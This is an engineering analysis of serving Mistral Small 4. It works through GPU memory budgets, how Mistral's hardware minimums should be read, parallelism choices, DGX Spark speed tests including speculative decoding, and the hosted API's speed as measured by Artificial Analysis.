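Park and colleagues tested tensor parallelism and expert parallelism on the H200s, and tensor parallelism was faster at every rate. With expert parallelism, the median time per token was 9.7, 14.4 and 29.3 ms at the three rates, which is 12 to 28 percent longer than with tensor parallelism.

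Expert parallelism can become faster than tensor parallelism at higher loads. *Moebius* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, on eight H200s with batches of 8 to 2,048 requests. Its version of expert parallelism also divides the requests among the GPUs, and each GPU computes attention for its own share. Tensor parallelism was up to 1.5 times as fast for small batches, and expert parallelism was up to 1.5 times as fast for large ones. The two were equally fast somewhere between 128 and 256 requests.

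Wang and colleagues give two reasons, communication and the work inside the experts. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange full vectors for every token in the batch, so the traffic grows with the batch. Expert parallelism sends each token's vector only to the GPUs that hold its experts, but every exchange takes a minimum time, which accounts for most of the communication time when there are few tokens. Inside the experts, each GPU handles the whole batch with tensor parallelism but only about an eighth of it with expert parallelism.

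They then replayed 3,107 requests, with two short bursts separated by five quiet minutes. In the quiet period, tensor parallelism took 37 ms per token and expert parallelism took 52 ms. During the bursts, the average wait for the first token reached 9.9 seconds with tensor parallelism and 2.0 seconds with expert parallelism. Their system, Moebius, switches between the two while requests are running. Each switch takes less than half a second, and the average wait for the first token with Moebius peaked at 3.1 seconds.

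The fastest way to divide Small 4 among GPUs may therefore depend on whether it serves one user or many. Mistral's "latency-optimized" and "throughput-optimized" setups could differ in this way, though Mistral doesn't say. Under heavy load, dividing the requests among GPUs would also avoid duplicating Small 4's compressed cache on every GPU. The crossover between 128 and 256 requests probably doesn't apply to Small 4, because it depends on the model, the chips and the number of GPUs. With two GPUs, both the communication and the difference in work per GPU are smaller than with eight.

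Uneven routing also causes more delay under expert parallelism, since each step has to wait for the busiest GPU. *XShare* reports that in DeepSeek-R1, a batch of 16 requests needed about 160 different experts, and the busiest GPU ran 25.6 of them on average. On a single GPU, uneven routing can even save time. When Mitra sent most of the 128 tokens in a batch to a few of a layer's 64 experts, Megablocks, an established program for MoE layers, took 2.22 ms instead of 3.32 ms.

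When a model is spread over many GPUs, communication can cancel the benefit of sparsity. *The qs Inequality* (2026) breaks down the decode time per token of a sparse and a dense model on 64 GPUs. With texts of about 1,000 tokens, the dense model spent ten times as long on arithmetic as the sparse one, but it was still faster overall because the sparse model spent 17 times as long on communication as on arithmetic. With long texts, the cache left room for only small batches, and the sparse model spent six times as long per token reading from memory as the dense one did. Small 4 can run on far fewer GPUs, so it should lose much less time to communication. The penalty for small batches doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, but Small 4's compressed cache makes it easier to keep batches large.

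## The hardware needed to serve the model

In the launch announcement, Mistral AI gives a short hardware list for companies that want to run Small 4 themselves:

| | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4x NVIDIA HGX H100 | 2x NVIDIA HGX H200 | 1x NVIDIA DGX B200 |
| Recommended | 4x NVIDIA HGX H100 | 4x NVIDIA HGX H200 | 2x NVIDIA DGX B200 |

An HGX is a board that carries several GPUs, and NVIDIA sells it with four or eight H100s or H200s. A DGX B200 is a complete machine with eight B200s and 1,440 GB of GPU memory, according to NVIDIA. Taken literally, the minimum is 16 or 32 H100s, 8 or 16 H200s, or 8 B200s. The recommended setup is 16 or 32 H100s or H200s, or 16 B200s.

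Even the smallest of these, two boards with four H200s each, has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, more than nine times the size of the FP8 weights. If Mistral meant single GPUs, the minimum setups would have 320 GB (four H100s), 282 GB (two H200s) and 180 GB (one B200), much closer to what the model needs.

NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* for its own packaged version of the model supports this reading. It counts individual GPUs and lists four H100s, or two or four H200s, the same numbers as in Mistral's two setups. Only the B200 numbers differ, with NVIDIA listing two or four and Mistral listing one or two. NVIDIA's catalogue page for the package also lists no support for spreading the model over several servers, so a company with four HGX servers would have to run separate copies on them.

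The memory totals are one point in favor of the literal reading. With four-GPU boards, the three minimums have 1,280, 1,128 and 1,440 GB, which are roughly equal, as one might expect of alternatives in a list. The single-GPU totals differ more, and one B200 has little more than half the memory of four H100s, though a memory budget can explain that difference.

### The memory budget

GPU memory has to hold the weights, the KV cache and some working space. In the main FP8 version, the weights take about 120 GB. That is one byte for each of the 119.4 billion parameters, plus about 1 GB because the image-processing parts and the output layer use two bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's matrix lists 113 GB of disk space, and *Mistral Small 4 Just Dropped* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Vast.ai, lists 111 GB. Both figures are probably in binary units of 1,024³ bytes, in which 120 GB is about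 112.

A forum user posting as William loaded the NVFP4 version on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop machine with 128 GB of memory, and shared the startup log in *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*. The log lists 65.8 GB for the weights, apparently in binary units, which would be about 71 GB in decimal units. Calculating the size with the experts in NVFP4 and everything else in BF16 gives nearly the same result. SGLang's guide gives a lower figure of about 60 GB, which seems to leave out the scale factors.

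The cache size in William's log also matches the one calculated from the model's dimensions. SGLang reserved 19.55 GB (in binary units) for 910,897 tokens, or 23 KB per token. A full context of 262,144 tokens therefore takes about 6 GB. William limited each request to 65,536 tokens and called this the practical ceiling for the machine, but the reserved space would hold three full contexts.

Working space is harder to predict because it depends on the software and its settings. In the log, pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations took about 2 GB. The drafting model for speculative decoding took about 5 GB, although its download is 390 MB. When William later turned on a faster scheduling mode, its extra buffers reduced the space left for the cache by about 270,000 tokens, or 6 GB.

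Servers also keep part of each GPU's memory free. The command in Mistral AI's model card lets vLLM use 80 percent of it. The next table applies that limit to the FP8 version, with tensor parallelism wherever there is more than one GPU. (NVIDIA's pages give a B200 either 180 or 192 GB, and the table uses the lower number.)

| Single GPUs | Usable memory per GPU | Weights per GPU | Left per GPU | Full contexts that fit |
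|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 H100s | 64 GB | 60 GB | 4 GB | 0 |
| 4 H100s | 64 GB | 30 GB | 34 GB | 5 |
| 1 H200 | 113 GB | 120 GB | None | 0 |
| 2 H200s | 113 GB | 60 GB | 53 GB | 8 |
| 1 B200 | 144 GB | 120 GB | 24 GB | 3 |
| 2 B200s | 144 GB | 60 GB | 84 GB | 13 |

The last column leaves out working space, so the real numbers are somewhat lower, but the smallest setups with room for a full context are still four H100s, two H200s and one B200, which match Mistral's minimums. Three H100s wouldn't work, because tensor parallelism has to divide the 32 attention heads evenly. The match is good evidence that Mistral meant single GPUs but named the boards and machines that contain them. Mistral hasn't confirmed this, so a company should ask before buying four servers.

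The table assumes that every GPU stores a full copy of the cache. Tensor parallelism divides a cache only by attention head, as Lee, Ha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Decode Context Parallelism with vLLM for Long Context Workloads*, and Small 4's heads share the cache, so it can't be divided this way. vLLM can avoid the redundant copies with decode context parallelism, where each GPU stores the entries for different tokens. SGLang has the same feature for MLA models. With decode context parallelism, two H200s could hold about 17 full contexts instead of 8.

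### Why the unused experts take up memory

All the experts have to stay in memory because the router can send any token to any of them, as the GPU provider Spheron notes in its server-sizing advice. By the distinct-experts formula, 100 tokens would use 96 percent of the experts, so even one short answer needs nearly the whole model.

Mistral's older models show the same pattern. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists a minimum GPU memory of 100 GB for Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 13 billion active parameters, and 28 GB for Mistral Nemo, a dense model with 12 billion parameters. The two models do about the same amount of parameter arithmetic per token, but Mixtral needs 3.6 times the memory.

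Someone with too little GPU memory can keep some of the experts in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model will run much more slowly. At 4.5 bits per weight, the routed experts that one token uses take up 2 GB across all layers. If the connection to the GPU carries 32 GB per second (an assumed but typical figure), fetching them takes 64 ms, which limits the model to about 16 tokens per second. The limit is higher if some of those experts are already on the GPU, and some programs avoid the transfer by running the experts on the main processor.

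Thunder Compute mentions community reports of single-digit speeds on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a company with an interest in renting out larger GPUs, but it is consistent with the calculation.

### How the deployment guides differ

The commands in Mistral's model cards, including the card for the NVFP4 version, split the model across two GPUs and allow the full context, but they don't specify which GPU to use. For the FP8 version, it is very unlikely to be the 80 GB H100, because the 80 percent memory limit would leave only 4 GB free on each GPU after the weights are loaded.

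vLLM's recipe runs the FP8 version on two H200s, two B200s or two MI300Xs, which are GPUs from AMD. For a single B200 it recommends NVFP4 and a reduced context. SGLang's guide is less cautious. It uses two GPUs for FP8 on H100s or H200s, but only one B200. Vast.ai's guide calls for two H200s or four H100s, and its page for the model recommends one B200 without naming a number format.

| Guide | H100s | H200s | B200s |
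|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI's minimum, read as single GPUs | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 4 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 |
| vLLM | Not listed | 2 | 2 |
| SGLang | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Vast.ai | 4 | 2 | 1 |

All five allow two H200s. The disagreement over H100s is probably due to differences in text length. The weights fit in the 160 GB of two H100s, and a server that used 90 percent of the memory instead of 80 percent would have 12 GB left on each GPU after loading them. SGLang's guide suggests lowering the context limit when memory is short, for example to 32,768 tokens, which take only 0.75 GB of cache. So two H100s can work for short requests, but they leave little room for long ones or for many users.

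Dell's copy of the model card lists compatible servers instead of GPU counts: the XE9680, XE8640 and R760xa with H100s, and the XE9680 with H200s. Each is a single server with at most eight GPUs, which is further evidence against reading the minimum literally as four HGX H100 boards. For the NVFP4 version, Dell lists only the XE9680 with H100s, even though that version needs less memory. The lists therefore probably reflect what Dell has tested rather than the minimum hardware that would work.

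### The warning about full contexts

vLLM's recipe warns that two H200s can run out of memory at the full 256k context. It suggests lowering the limit to 131,072 or 65,536 tokens, or switching to NVFP4. The memory budget doesn't predict this problem. Each H200 has about 81 GB left after loading its half of the weights, and a full context takes 6 GB. The advice to reduce the context on one B200 with NVFP4 is just as puzzling, because that setup leaves about 109 GB.

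The number of requests doesn't explain it either. The recipe allows 128 at a time, and 128 full contexts would need 773 GB, but vLLM doesn't reserve that much memory in advance. At startup, it checks whether one request of the maximum length fits. If the cache fills up later, some requests wait.

The recipe's advice does make sense if the software stores full keys and values instead of MLA's compressed summaries. *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)* (2026) describes how a forum user ran the model that way on a DGX Spark the day after its release. None of the MLA programs in the user's version of vLLM could run the model on that machine, so the user switched MLA off. vLLM then failed to start with a limit of 42,000 tokens, because a request of that length needed 23.07 GB and only 22.96 GB was free.

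In binary units, 23.07 GB for 42,000 tokens is 590 KB per token. This is exactly what the model's dimensions give for full keys and values, and about 26 times as much as with MLA. A full context would take 155 GB. Tensor parallelism can divide full keys and values between two GPUs, so each would hold half:

| Version, GPUs and context | Needed per GPU with MLA | Needed per GPU without MLA | Memory per GPU |
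|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, two H200s, 262,144 tokens | 66 GB | 138 GB | 141 GB |
| FP8, two H200s, 131,072 tokens | 63 GB | 99 GB | 141 GB |
| NVFP4, two H200s, 262,144 tokens | 41 GB | 113 GB | 141 GB |
| NVFP4, one B200, 262,144 tokens | 77 GB | 225 GB | 180 GB |
| NVFP4, two B200s, 262,144 tokens | 41 GB | 113 GB | 180 GB |

Without MLA, the first setup would have 3 GB of working space per GPU, so it would almost certainly fail. Halving the context or switching to NVFP4, as in the recipe, would solve the problem. One B200 with NVFP4 would need a reduced context, but two would not, which also matches the recipe. With MLA, all five setups fit easily. Another user in William's forum thread reported running the model in vLLM with a 256k limit, but had not tested a text of that length.

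The match is close, but it doesn't prove that MLA was off. The recipe's commands don't disable it, and the desktop user's error shows that vLLM stopped instead of automatically falling back to full keys and values. The recipe's memory estimate may have come from the formula for ordinary attention. Its advice may also be standard, since vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, a recipe for a dense model, also recommends a shorter context when the cache doesn't fit.

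Anyone who gets this error should first check whether the server is using MLA. Mistral's command explicitly selects an MLA program, while vLLM's recipe leaves the choice to the software. Switching to the NVFP4 version may not be a good fix for people who need long texts, because Mistral AI warns that this version performs worse on long contexts.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or training the model further on new data, takes far more memory than serving it. The GPUs also have to store a gradient for each parameter they train and the running statistics that the training method uses to adjust that parameter. A common setup needs 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.9 TB to train all of Small 4.

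NVIDIA tested its recipe for fine-tuning Mistral Small 4 on questions about medical images using four servers with eight H100s each, which have 2,560 GB of GPU memory in total. The four servers match a literal reading of "4x NVIDIA HGX H100", so Mistral could conceivably have had training in mind when it wrote its hardware list. However, the list doesn't mention training, and the 1,440 GB in one DGX B200 would be too little for the common training setup.

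### Who can run Small 3 but not Small 4

Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists a minimum of 60 GB of GPU memory for Small 3, 3.1 and 3.2, so one H100 can run any of them in BF16. The server maker Fsas Technologies ran Small 3.1 in FP8 and Small 3.2 in BF16 on a single RTX PRO 6000 for its *LLM Inference Performance Benchmark* (2026). The GPU rental service Clore.ai says Small 3.1 takes about 16 GB with 4-bit weights and fits on an RTX 4090.

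| Hardware | GPU memory | Small 3 | Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 4-bit | Only with most of the weights in ordinary memory |
| One H100 | 80 GB | BF16 | 4-bit, with very little room for the cache |
| One RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | BF16 | NVFP4 |
| One DGX Spark | 128 GB, shared with the rest of the system | BF16 | NVFP4 |
| Two H200s | 282 GB | BF16 | FP8 |

The entry for Small 4 on the RTX PRO 6000 comes from the memory budget, which leaves about 25 GB for everything except the weights. People with one gaming card can therefore run Small 3 but can't run Small 4 at a useful speed. A company with a single H100 is in the same position unless it accepts 4-bit weights and short texts. Thunder Compute advises treating Small 4 on one H100 as an experiment.

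A company with four H100s can run either one copy of Small 4 or four copies of Small 3, one on each GPU. Small 4 gives higher throughput only if it completes more than four times as many requests per second as a single copy of Small 3.

Small 3's memory advantage shrinks as a server processes more tokens at once. In FP8, Small 4's weights take 96 GB more than Small 3's, but its cache takes 141 KB less for each token in progress. If each model runs as a single copy on its own server and Small 4's GPUs don't duplicate the cache, Small 3 needs more memory than Small 4 above about 680,000 tokens, or 83 requests of 8,192 tokens each. If Small 4's GPUs hold two full copies of the cache, the threshold rises to about 100 such requests.

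## Speed measured on a desktop machine

Within days of the launch, owners of NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop began posting speed tests of Mistral Small 4's NVFP4 version on NVIDIA's developer forum. NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview* gives the Spark's memory bandwidth as 273 GB per second, about one-eighteenth of an H200's. Reading weights therefore takes up a far larger share of each decode step than on a data-centre GPU, so the Spark is a good machine for checking the roofline calculation.

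### One request without speculative decoding

A user in *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang* got the cleanest result by running Mistral's NVFP4 weights in vLLM 0.21 without a drafting model. One testing tool measured 29.5 tokens per second for a single request and a total of 72 tokens per second for four simultaneous requests. A second tool measured nearly the same speeds, with 34.2 ms per token for a single request.

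The theoretical limit depends on which layers are in NVFP4. *Mistral-Small-4-119B-Heretic-NVFP4*, the page for a third-party build of a modified Small 4, lists the routed and shared experts in NVFP4 and the attention, routers and output layer in BF16. Marie (2026), in *The Fastest and Cheapest 120B LLM?*, describes the official version similarly and gives its size as 70.8 GB. Given the parameter counts, the same split would produce exactly that size, so Mistral very probably used it.

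| Part | Format | Weights used per token (billions) | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four routed experts per layer | NVFP4 | 3.62 | 2.04 GB |
| Shared experts | NVFP4 | 0.91 | 0.51 GB |
| Attention and routers | BF16 | 1.03 | 2.06 GB |
| Output layer | BF16 | 0.54 | 1.07 GB |
| Total | | 6.10 | 5.68 GB |

Reading 5.68 GB for each token takes the Spark at least 20.8 ms, so it can't generate more than 48 tokens per second. The measured speed of 29.5 tokens per second is 61 percent of that limit. The BF16 parts hold a quarter of the weights a token uses but account for 55 percent of the data read. If all the weights were in NVFP4, the limit would be about 80 tokens per second.

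Some of the shortfall is normal for this machine. In JetsonHacks' *llama.cpp on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025), the dense model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B generated 29.4 tokens per second in an 8-bit format. Its file is 8.1 GB, so it used at most 87 percent of the memory bandwidth, or a little over 80 percent excluding the embedding table, which it hardly reads. At that efficiency, Small 4 would need 24 to 26 ms per token. The other 8 to 10 ms probably goes to small matrix operations, routing and the fixed delay of starting each GPU operation, which researchers have also measured in other sparse models. Even so, Small 4 generates tokens as fast as the Qwen model, which has one-sixteenth as many parameters.

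William, the user who started the thread, wanted Small 4 to match GPT-OSS 120B, which he put at about 50 to 60 tokens per second. JetsonHacks measured 52.9 for that model, 1.8 times Small 4's speed, although the two are almost the same size. GPT-OSS has somewhat fewer active parameters, about 5.1 billion, and its file averages 4.3 bits per parameter, compared with 4.7 for Small 4's NVFP4 version. The lower average suggests that GPT-OSS stores its attention and output layers in a more compact format than BF16. Mistral's FP8 version of Small 4 already stores attention in one byte per weight, and doing the same in the NVFP4 version would raise the limit from 48 to 59 tokens per second. The two models also ran on different software, so the weights may not explain the whole gap.

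### The cache and long texts

The compressed cache took about 23 KB per token in William's startup log, as predicted. With short texts, the compression makes almost no difference to speed. A user in *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)* averaged seven runs of 1,000 tokens and got 27.7 tokens per second with MLA off and 28.0 with it on. This matches the roofline prediction, because full keys and values for 500 tokens, the average length during such a run, take up only 0.3 GB, which adds about 1 ms of reading per token.

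In another test in the same thread, the reported generation speed falls from 33.2 tokens per second after a 2,000-token prompt to 17.7 after a 60,000-token prompt, but the tester didn't time generation directly. The speeds match the result of subtracting an estimated prefill time from the total, and the estimates look wrong. The table lists 5.4 seconds of prefill for both 2,000-token and 8,000-token prompts, but at its stated rate of 2,600 tokens per second, the shorter prompt would take less than a second.

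The roofline suggests a milder slowdown. At 60,000 tokens, generating each token requires reading another 1.4 GB from the cache, which takes about 5 ms, so generation should fall to roughly 26 tokens per second. The 256-token answer would then take 10 of the measured 36 seconds. That leaves 26 seconds to process the prompt, or about 2,300 tokens per second, which is plausible because attention slows prefill as the prompt gets longer.

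### Several requests at once

With four requests in vLLM 0.21, the time per token rose from 34.2 to 51.9 ms. The distinct-experts formula predicts that four tokens use 15.3 experts per layer. A step would then read 11.4 GB, which takes at least 42 ms and limits total speed to 96 tokens per second. The measured total was 72 tokens per second, 75 percent of that limit. This is a higher fraction than for a single request, presumably because the four tokens share the fixed delays.

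These two times also give a rough idea of how much the tokens overlapped in the experts they used. In the extra 17.7 ms, the Spark can read at most 4.8 GB, enough for 9.5 more experts per layer. If the fixed delays stayed the same, the four tokens used at most about 13.5 different experts per layer, somewhat fewer than expected if each token's experts were selected independently. This is weak evidence, because the GPU may also work more efficiently with four tokens than with one.

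An earlier build of vLLM produced a total of 100 tokens per second for ten simultaneous requests, or 10 for each user. The limit for ten requests is 128 tokens per second in total.

JetsonHacks tested a sparse and a dense model on the Spark under rising load, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. GPT-OSS 120B, like Small 4, picks 4 of 128 experts. The figures are total tokens per second while writing answers:

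| Requests at once | GPT-OSS 120B (sparse) | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 80.9 | 91.9 |
| 16 | 166.1 | 244.7 |
| 32 | 223.5 | 370.4 |

The sparse model is 1.5 times as fast as the dense model for one user, but the dense model is faster at four or more simultaneous requests. The roofline predicts the same reversal for Small 4 and Small 3. If all of Small 3's weights are in NVFP4 and texts are short, Small 3 should overtake Small 4 at about five requests on the Spark. With longer texts, Small 4's compressed cache would raise that number.

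### How speculative decoding works

William ran Small 4 in SGLang with speculative decoding, using a small drafting model that Mistral released alongside it. The drafting model uses a method called EAGLE, in which it also receives some of Small 4's internal vectors.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France". One step then goes as follows:

1. The drafting model proposes the next token, " is". It adds this to the text and proposes " the", then adds that and proposes " city".
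2. The large model processes the latest confirmed token and the three drafts together, as it would process a short prompt. This gives its own choice of next token after each of the four.
3. The server compares the choices in order. After "France" the large model also chooses " is", so the first draft stands. After " is" it chooses " Paris" instead of " the".
4. The server keeps " is" and " Paris" and discards the rest, because the third draft followed a wrong token. The next step starts from " Paris".

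This step produced two tokens. A step always produces at least one, because the large model supplies the correction, and at most four, because it adds a token of its own when all three drafts are right. The text is the same as the large model would have written alone, apart from small rounding differences. (When a server picks tokens at random from the model's probabilities, a slightly different acceptance rule keeps those probabilities unchanged.)

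If each draft is right with probability $a$, given that the drafts before it were right, the average number of tokens per step is

$$A = 1 + a + a^2 + a^3$$

SGLang's term for $A$ is "accept length." In William's single-request tests, $A$ was between 2.0 and 2.3, which corresponds to drafts being right 54 to 64 percent of the time. Speculative decoding is faster only if $A$ is larger than the time of a speculative step divided by the time of an ordinary step.

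### Why it helped so little

William's first tests gave 23.4 and 26.8 tokens per second for one request and 79.4 for sixteen. A newer scheduling mode raised the speed to 27.7 for one request and 92.6 for sixteen. A single request therefore ran slightly slower in SGLang with a drafting model than in vLLM without one. Nobody in the thread published SGLang's speed with drafting off, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of drafting from the difference in software. Still, the amount of data read explains most of the result.

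If tokens choose their experts independently, checking four positions reads 2.7 times as many weights as writing one token, but only 2.0 times as much data, because the attention and output-layer weights, which are stored in BF16, are read once whether there is one token or four. Drafting adds to the data read. The drafting model's file is 390 MB in FP8, too small to contain a full output table, so it probably uses the large model's. In that case, each draft reads about 1.5 GB, and three drafts read 4.4 GB.

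The last column below assumes that neighbouring tokens share experts as much as Ranjan and colleagues found in Qwen3-30B:

| | No drafting | Three drafts, independent choices | Three drafts, shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different experts per layer | 4 | 15.3 | 10.2 |
| Read by the large model | 5.7 GB | 11.4 GB | 8.9 GB |
| Read for drafting | None | 4.4 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Shortest possible step | 20.8 ms | 58 ms | 49 ms |
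| Tokens per step | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Upper limit on speed | 48 tokens/s | 40 tokens/s | 47 tokens/s |

Even with the highest accept length William measured, speculative decoding is at best as fast as ordinary decoding. The measured times are consistent with this. A step in SGLang took about 85 ms (2.3 tokens at 37 ms each), 2.5 times as long as an ordinary step in vLLM.

Shorter drafts should suit this model better. If each step drafts one token and that token is right 64 percent of the time, the step produces an average of 1.64 tokens for 33 ms of reading, which limits speed to 49 tokens per second. That is slightly above the limit without drafting, though the fixed delays of each step would also matter more.

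The user running vLLM 0.21 expected 40 to 45 tokens per second once EAGLE works there. If vLLM still adds 13 ms per step, the table's two drafting columns give about 32 and 37 tokens per second. Reaching 40 would require roughly 2.5 tokens per step even with shared experts, which is possible for predictable text such as code.

Drafting helps even less when the server is busy, because every request adds four positions to the batch:

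| Requests at once | Speculative decoding | Measured total | Roofline limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No (vLLM) | 29.5 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s |
| 4 | No (vLLM) | 72 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s |
| 1 | Yes (SGLang) | 27.7 tokens/s | 38 tokens/s |
| 4 | Yes (SGLang) | 49.3 tokens/s | 71 tokens/s |
| 16 | Yes (SGLang) | 92.6 tokens/s | 149 tokens/s |

The limits with drafting assume 2.2 tokens per step, as in William's later tests, and that experts are chosen independently for each position. At four requests, the server checks 16 positions with drafting and needs about 51 experts per layer, compared with 15 without it. Without drafting, vLLM was 1.5 times as fast, and the limits differ by nearly as much. William couldn't test larger batches because SGLang crashed at 32 requests.

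NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, another large sparse model, has 12 billion active parameters. vLLM (2026) measured it at 22.7 to 23.7 tokens per second on a DGX Spark without speculative decoding. The forum post *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark* reports 23.45 tokens per second with speculative decoding, on a different build of the software.

The result may not carry over to faster GPUs. Marie found that Nemotron ran faster on NVIDIA's B200 with five drafts per step than with three. A B200 reads weights so quickly that fixed delays take up a much larger share of each step, and drafting spreads those delays over several tokens. Mistral's advice to use its drafting model for higher throughput could therefore be sound on the hardware Mistral recommends, even though drafting brings no gain on the Spark.

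### A dense model of the same size

Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral AI describes as a dense model with 128 billion parameters, shows how fast the Spark can run a model without sparsity. In *Performance report*, a user who tested an NVFP4 version found that its weights took up 72.91 GiB (78.3 GB). The Spark has to read nearly all of that for every token, which limits it to about 3.5 tokens per second.

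| One request on a DGX Spark | Small 4 (sparse) | Medium 3.5 (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 119 billion | 128 billion |
| Data read per token | 5.7 GB | 78.3 GB |
| Limit without drafting | 48 tokens/s | 3.5 tokens/s |
| Measured without drafting | 29.5 tokens/s | About 2 tokens/s |
| Measured with drafting | 23 to 28 tokens/s | 7 to 9 tokens/s |

Without drafting, Small 4 is about 15 times as fast as Medium 3.5, close to the 14-fold difference in data read. This speedup is the clearest measured benefit of the sparse design, and it makes a model of this size usable for a single user with a fixed amount of memory. It is less relevant to Mistral's claims, which compare Small 4 with Small 3, a model a fifth the size of Medium 3.5.

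Speculative decoding works much better for Medium 3.5 than for Small 4. A dense model reads the same weights whether it checks one position or four, so each accepted draft token adds almost no time. The user got 6.9 tokens per second on a question-and-answer task and 9.1 on a long coding task. Since the Spark can read the weights at most 3.5 times per second, each step must have produced an average of at least 2.0 and 2.6 tokens, respectively. The drafts for Small 4 were about as accurate as those for Medium 3.5 on the question-and-answer task, so the difference comes from the time it takes to check them.

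Drafting explains only part of the jump from 2 to 9. The slower figure is from llama.cpp and the faster ones are from vLLM. With three drafts, a step produces at most four tokens, so drafting alone can't make a model 4.5 times as fast. Compared with the theoretical limit of 3.5, the gain is 2.0 to 2.6 times, which is a safer minimum.

### What this implies for Small 3

These Spark tests don't include Small 3, but the roofline gives an upper limit on its speed. With every weight at 4.5 bits, Small 3 reads 12.9 GB per token, so without drafting it can't write more than 21 tokens per second, which is below Small 4's measured 29.5. If Small 3 used the bandwidth as well as the dense 7B model does, it would take 54 to 58 ms per token, and Small 4's 34 ms would be 37 to 42 percent less.

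This estimate is very close to Mistral's 40 percent. Part of the agreement is luck, since Mistral presumably tested on data-centre GPUs and the estimate combines results from two programs. Still, it makes a 40 percent reduction believable for a single user on a machine limited by memory bandwidth.

Drafting could remove Small 4's speed advantage over Small 3. If Small 3 had a drafting model as large and as accurate as Small 4's, it would write 2.3 tokens in roughly 70 to 75 ms, or a little over 30 per second, about the same as Small 4. One result in the thread gives this some support. The user with vLLM 0.21 lists Qwen 3.6 27B at 21.8 tokens per second with 22 GB of weights. Reading all the weights for every token would require 480 GB per second of memory bandwidth, far more than the Spark has. If the model is dense, as the user's comments suggest, it must have produced about two tokens per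 step.

### How reliable the forum results are

The single-request speed is fairly well supported. Users with three different software setups measured 27.7, 28.0 and 29.5 tokens per second without drafting, all below the physical limit by a plausible margin. Their posts include full commands and version numbers, so anyone with a Spark can rerun the tests. Mistral has published less detail about its own tests.

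Other figures in the same posts are less credible. In the vLLM 0.21 test, the model took only 113 ms to produce a first token for prompts averaging 526 tokens. A prompt of that length needs nearly every expert, and reading them takes about 250 ms, so the server had probably stored the prompts from an earlier run. The user's other tool measured 336 ms for 512 tokens, which is possible. William called a time to first token of 73 ms "excellent", but the next run with the same settings took 291 ms.

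William also concluded that the newer scheduling mode doubles throughput. It nearly did in one test with very short answers, where output rose from 30.7 to 59.0 tokens per second at eight requests. In his longer series of tests, the gain was 8 to 18 percent, so the first result was probably due in large part to an unusually slow baseline.

Published results may also lean towards the setups that worked, because users choose what to publish and several early versions of the software couldn't run the model properly on this machine. In another thread on NVIDIA's forum, about the release of the NVFP4 version, one user wrote that a test of Small 4 went so badly that they never posted it to a public results site. It's unclear from the comment whether the speed or the answers were bad.

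The ranking of models can also change with the hardware. Small 4 is faster than Nemotron 3 Super on the Spark, as its fewer active parameters would suggest, but on B200s Marie found Nemotron significantly faster at decoding and Small 4 less efficient overall. Nemotron's setup there included drafting and the command for Small 4 did not, which may explain part of the difference. Times from a Spark can't simply be scaled to a data-centre GPU, because an H200 would cut the 21 ms of reading to about 1.2 ms, and Small 4's speed would then depend mostly on delays that barely show in the Spark tests.

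## Speed measured on Mistral's hosted service

Mistral also sells access to Small 4 through its API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model online. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, measures the API's speed several times a day, and Mistral is the only host of Small 4 that it tracks. The measurements show how long customers wait, but not which hardware the model runs on or how many other requests share that hardware.

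### How Artificial Analysis measures speed

Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis based a model's headline figures on single requests with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. It sent these eight times a day and published the median of the past 72 hours. Time to first token ran from sending the request to receiving the first token, so it included network travel and queueing as well as prefill. The company's *LLM Performance Leaderboard* defines output speed as the tokens received per second after the first ones arrive.

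Artificial Analysis changed its method on 3 November, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. It now sends prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, along with tasks in which the model uses tools over several turns. These tests run every six hours with several requests in progress at once, and the headline figures are averages over the past five days. Hosts are not allowed to give the test requests special treatment, and Artificial Analysis checks this by sending the same requests from separate accounts.

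Output speed now covers the whole request, including the wait for the first token, which lowers the figure even if the service stays the same. In late October, Artificial Analysis listed Small 4 without reasoning at 164 tokens per second after a wait of 0.92 seconds. A 500-token answer therefore took 0.92 + 500/164 = 3.97 seconds, or 126 tokens per second under the new definition. A 2,500-token answer would drop less, to about 155, because the wait is a smaller part of the total. Speeds from before and after the change therefore aren't directly comparable.

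Artificial Analysis uses a newer measure, time per task, to estimate how long a model takes on the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of knowledge, coding and office work. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company divides the number of tokens a model writes per task by the model's output speed, rather than timing the tasks directly.

### Small 4 since April

These output speeds, in tokens per second, all use the old definition:

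| Date in 2026 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 April | 120 | 142 |
| 2 September | 142 | 165 |
| 25 October | Not listed | 179 |
| 26 October | 164 | 186 |
| 1 November | 162 | 172 |

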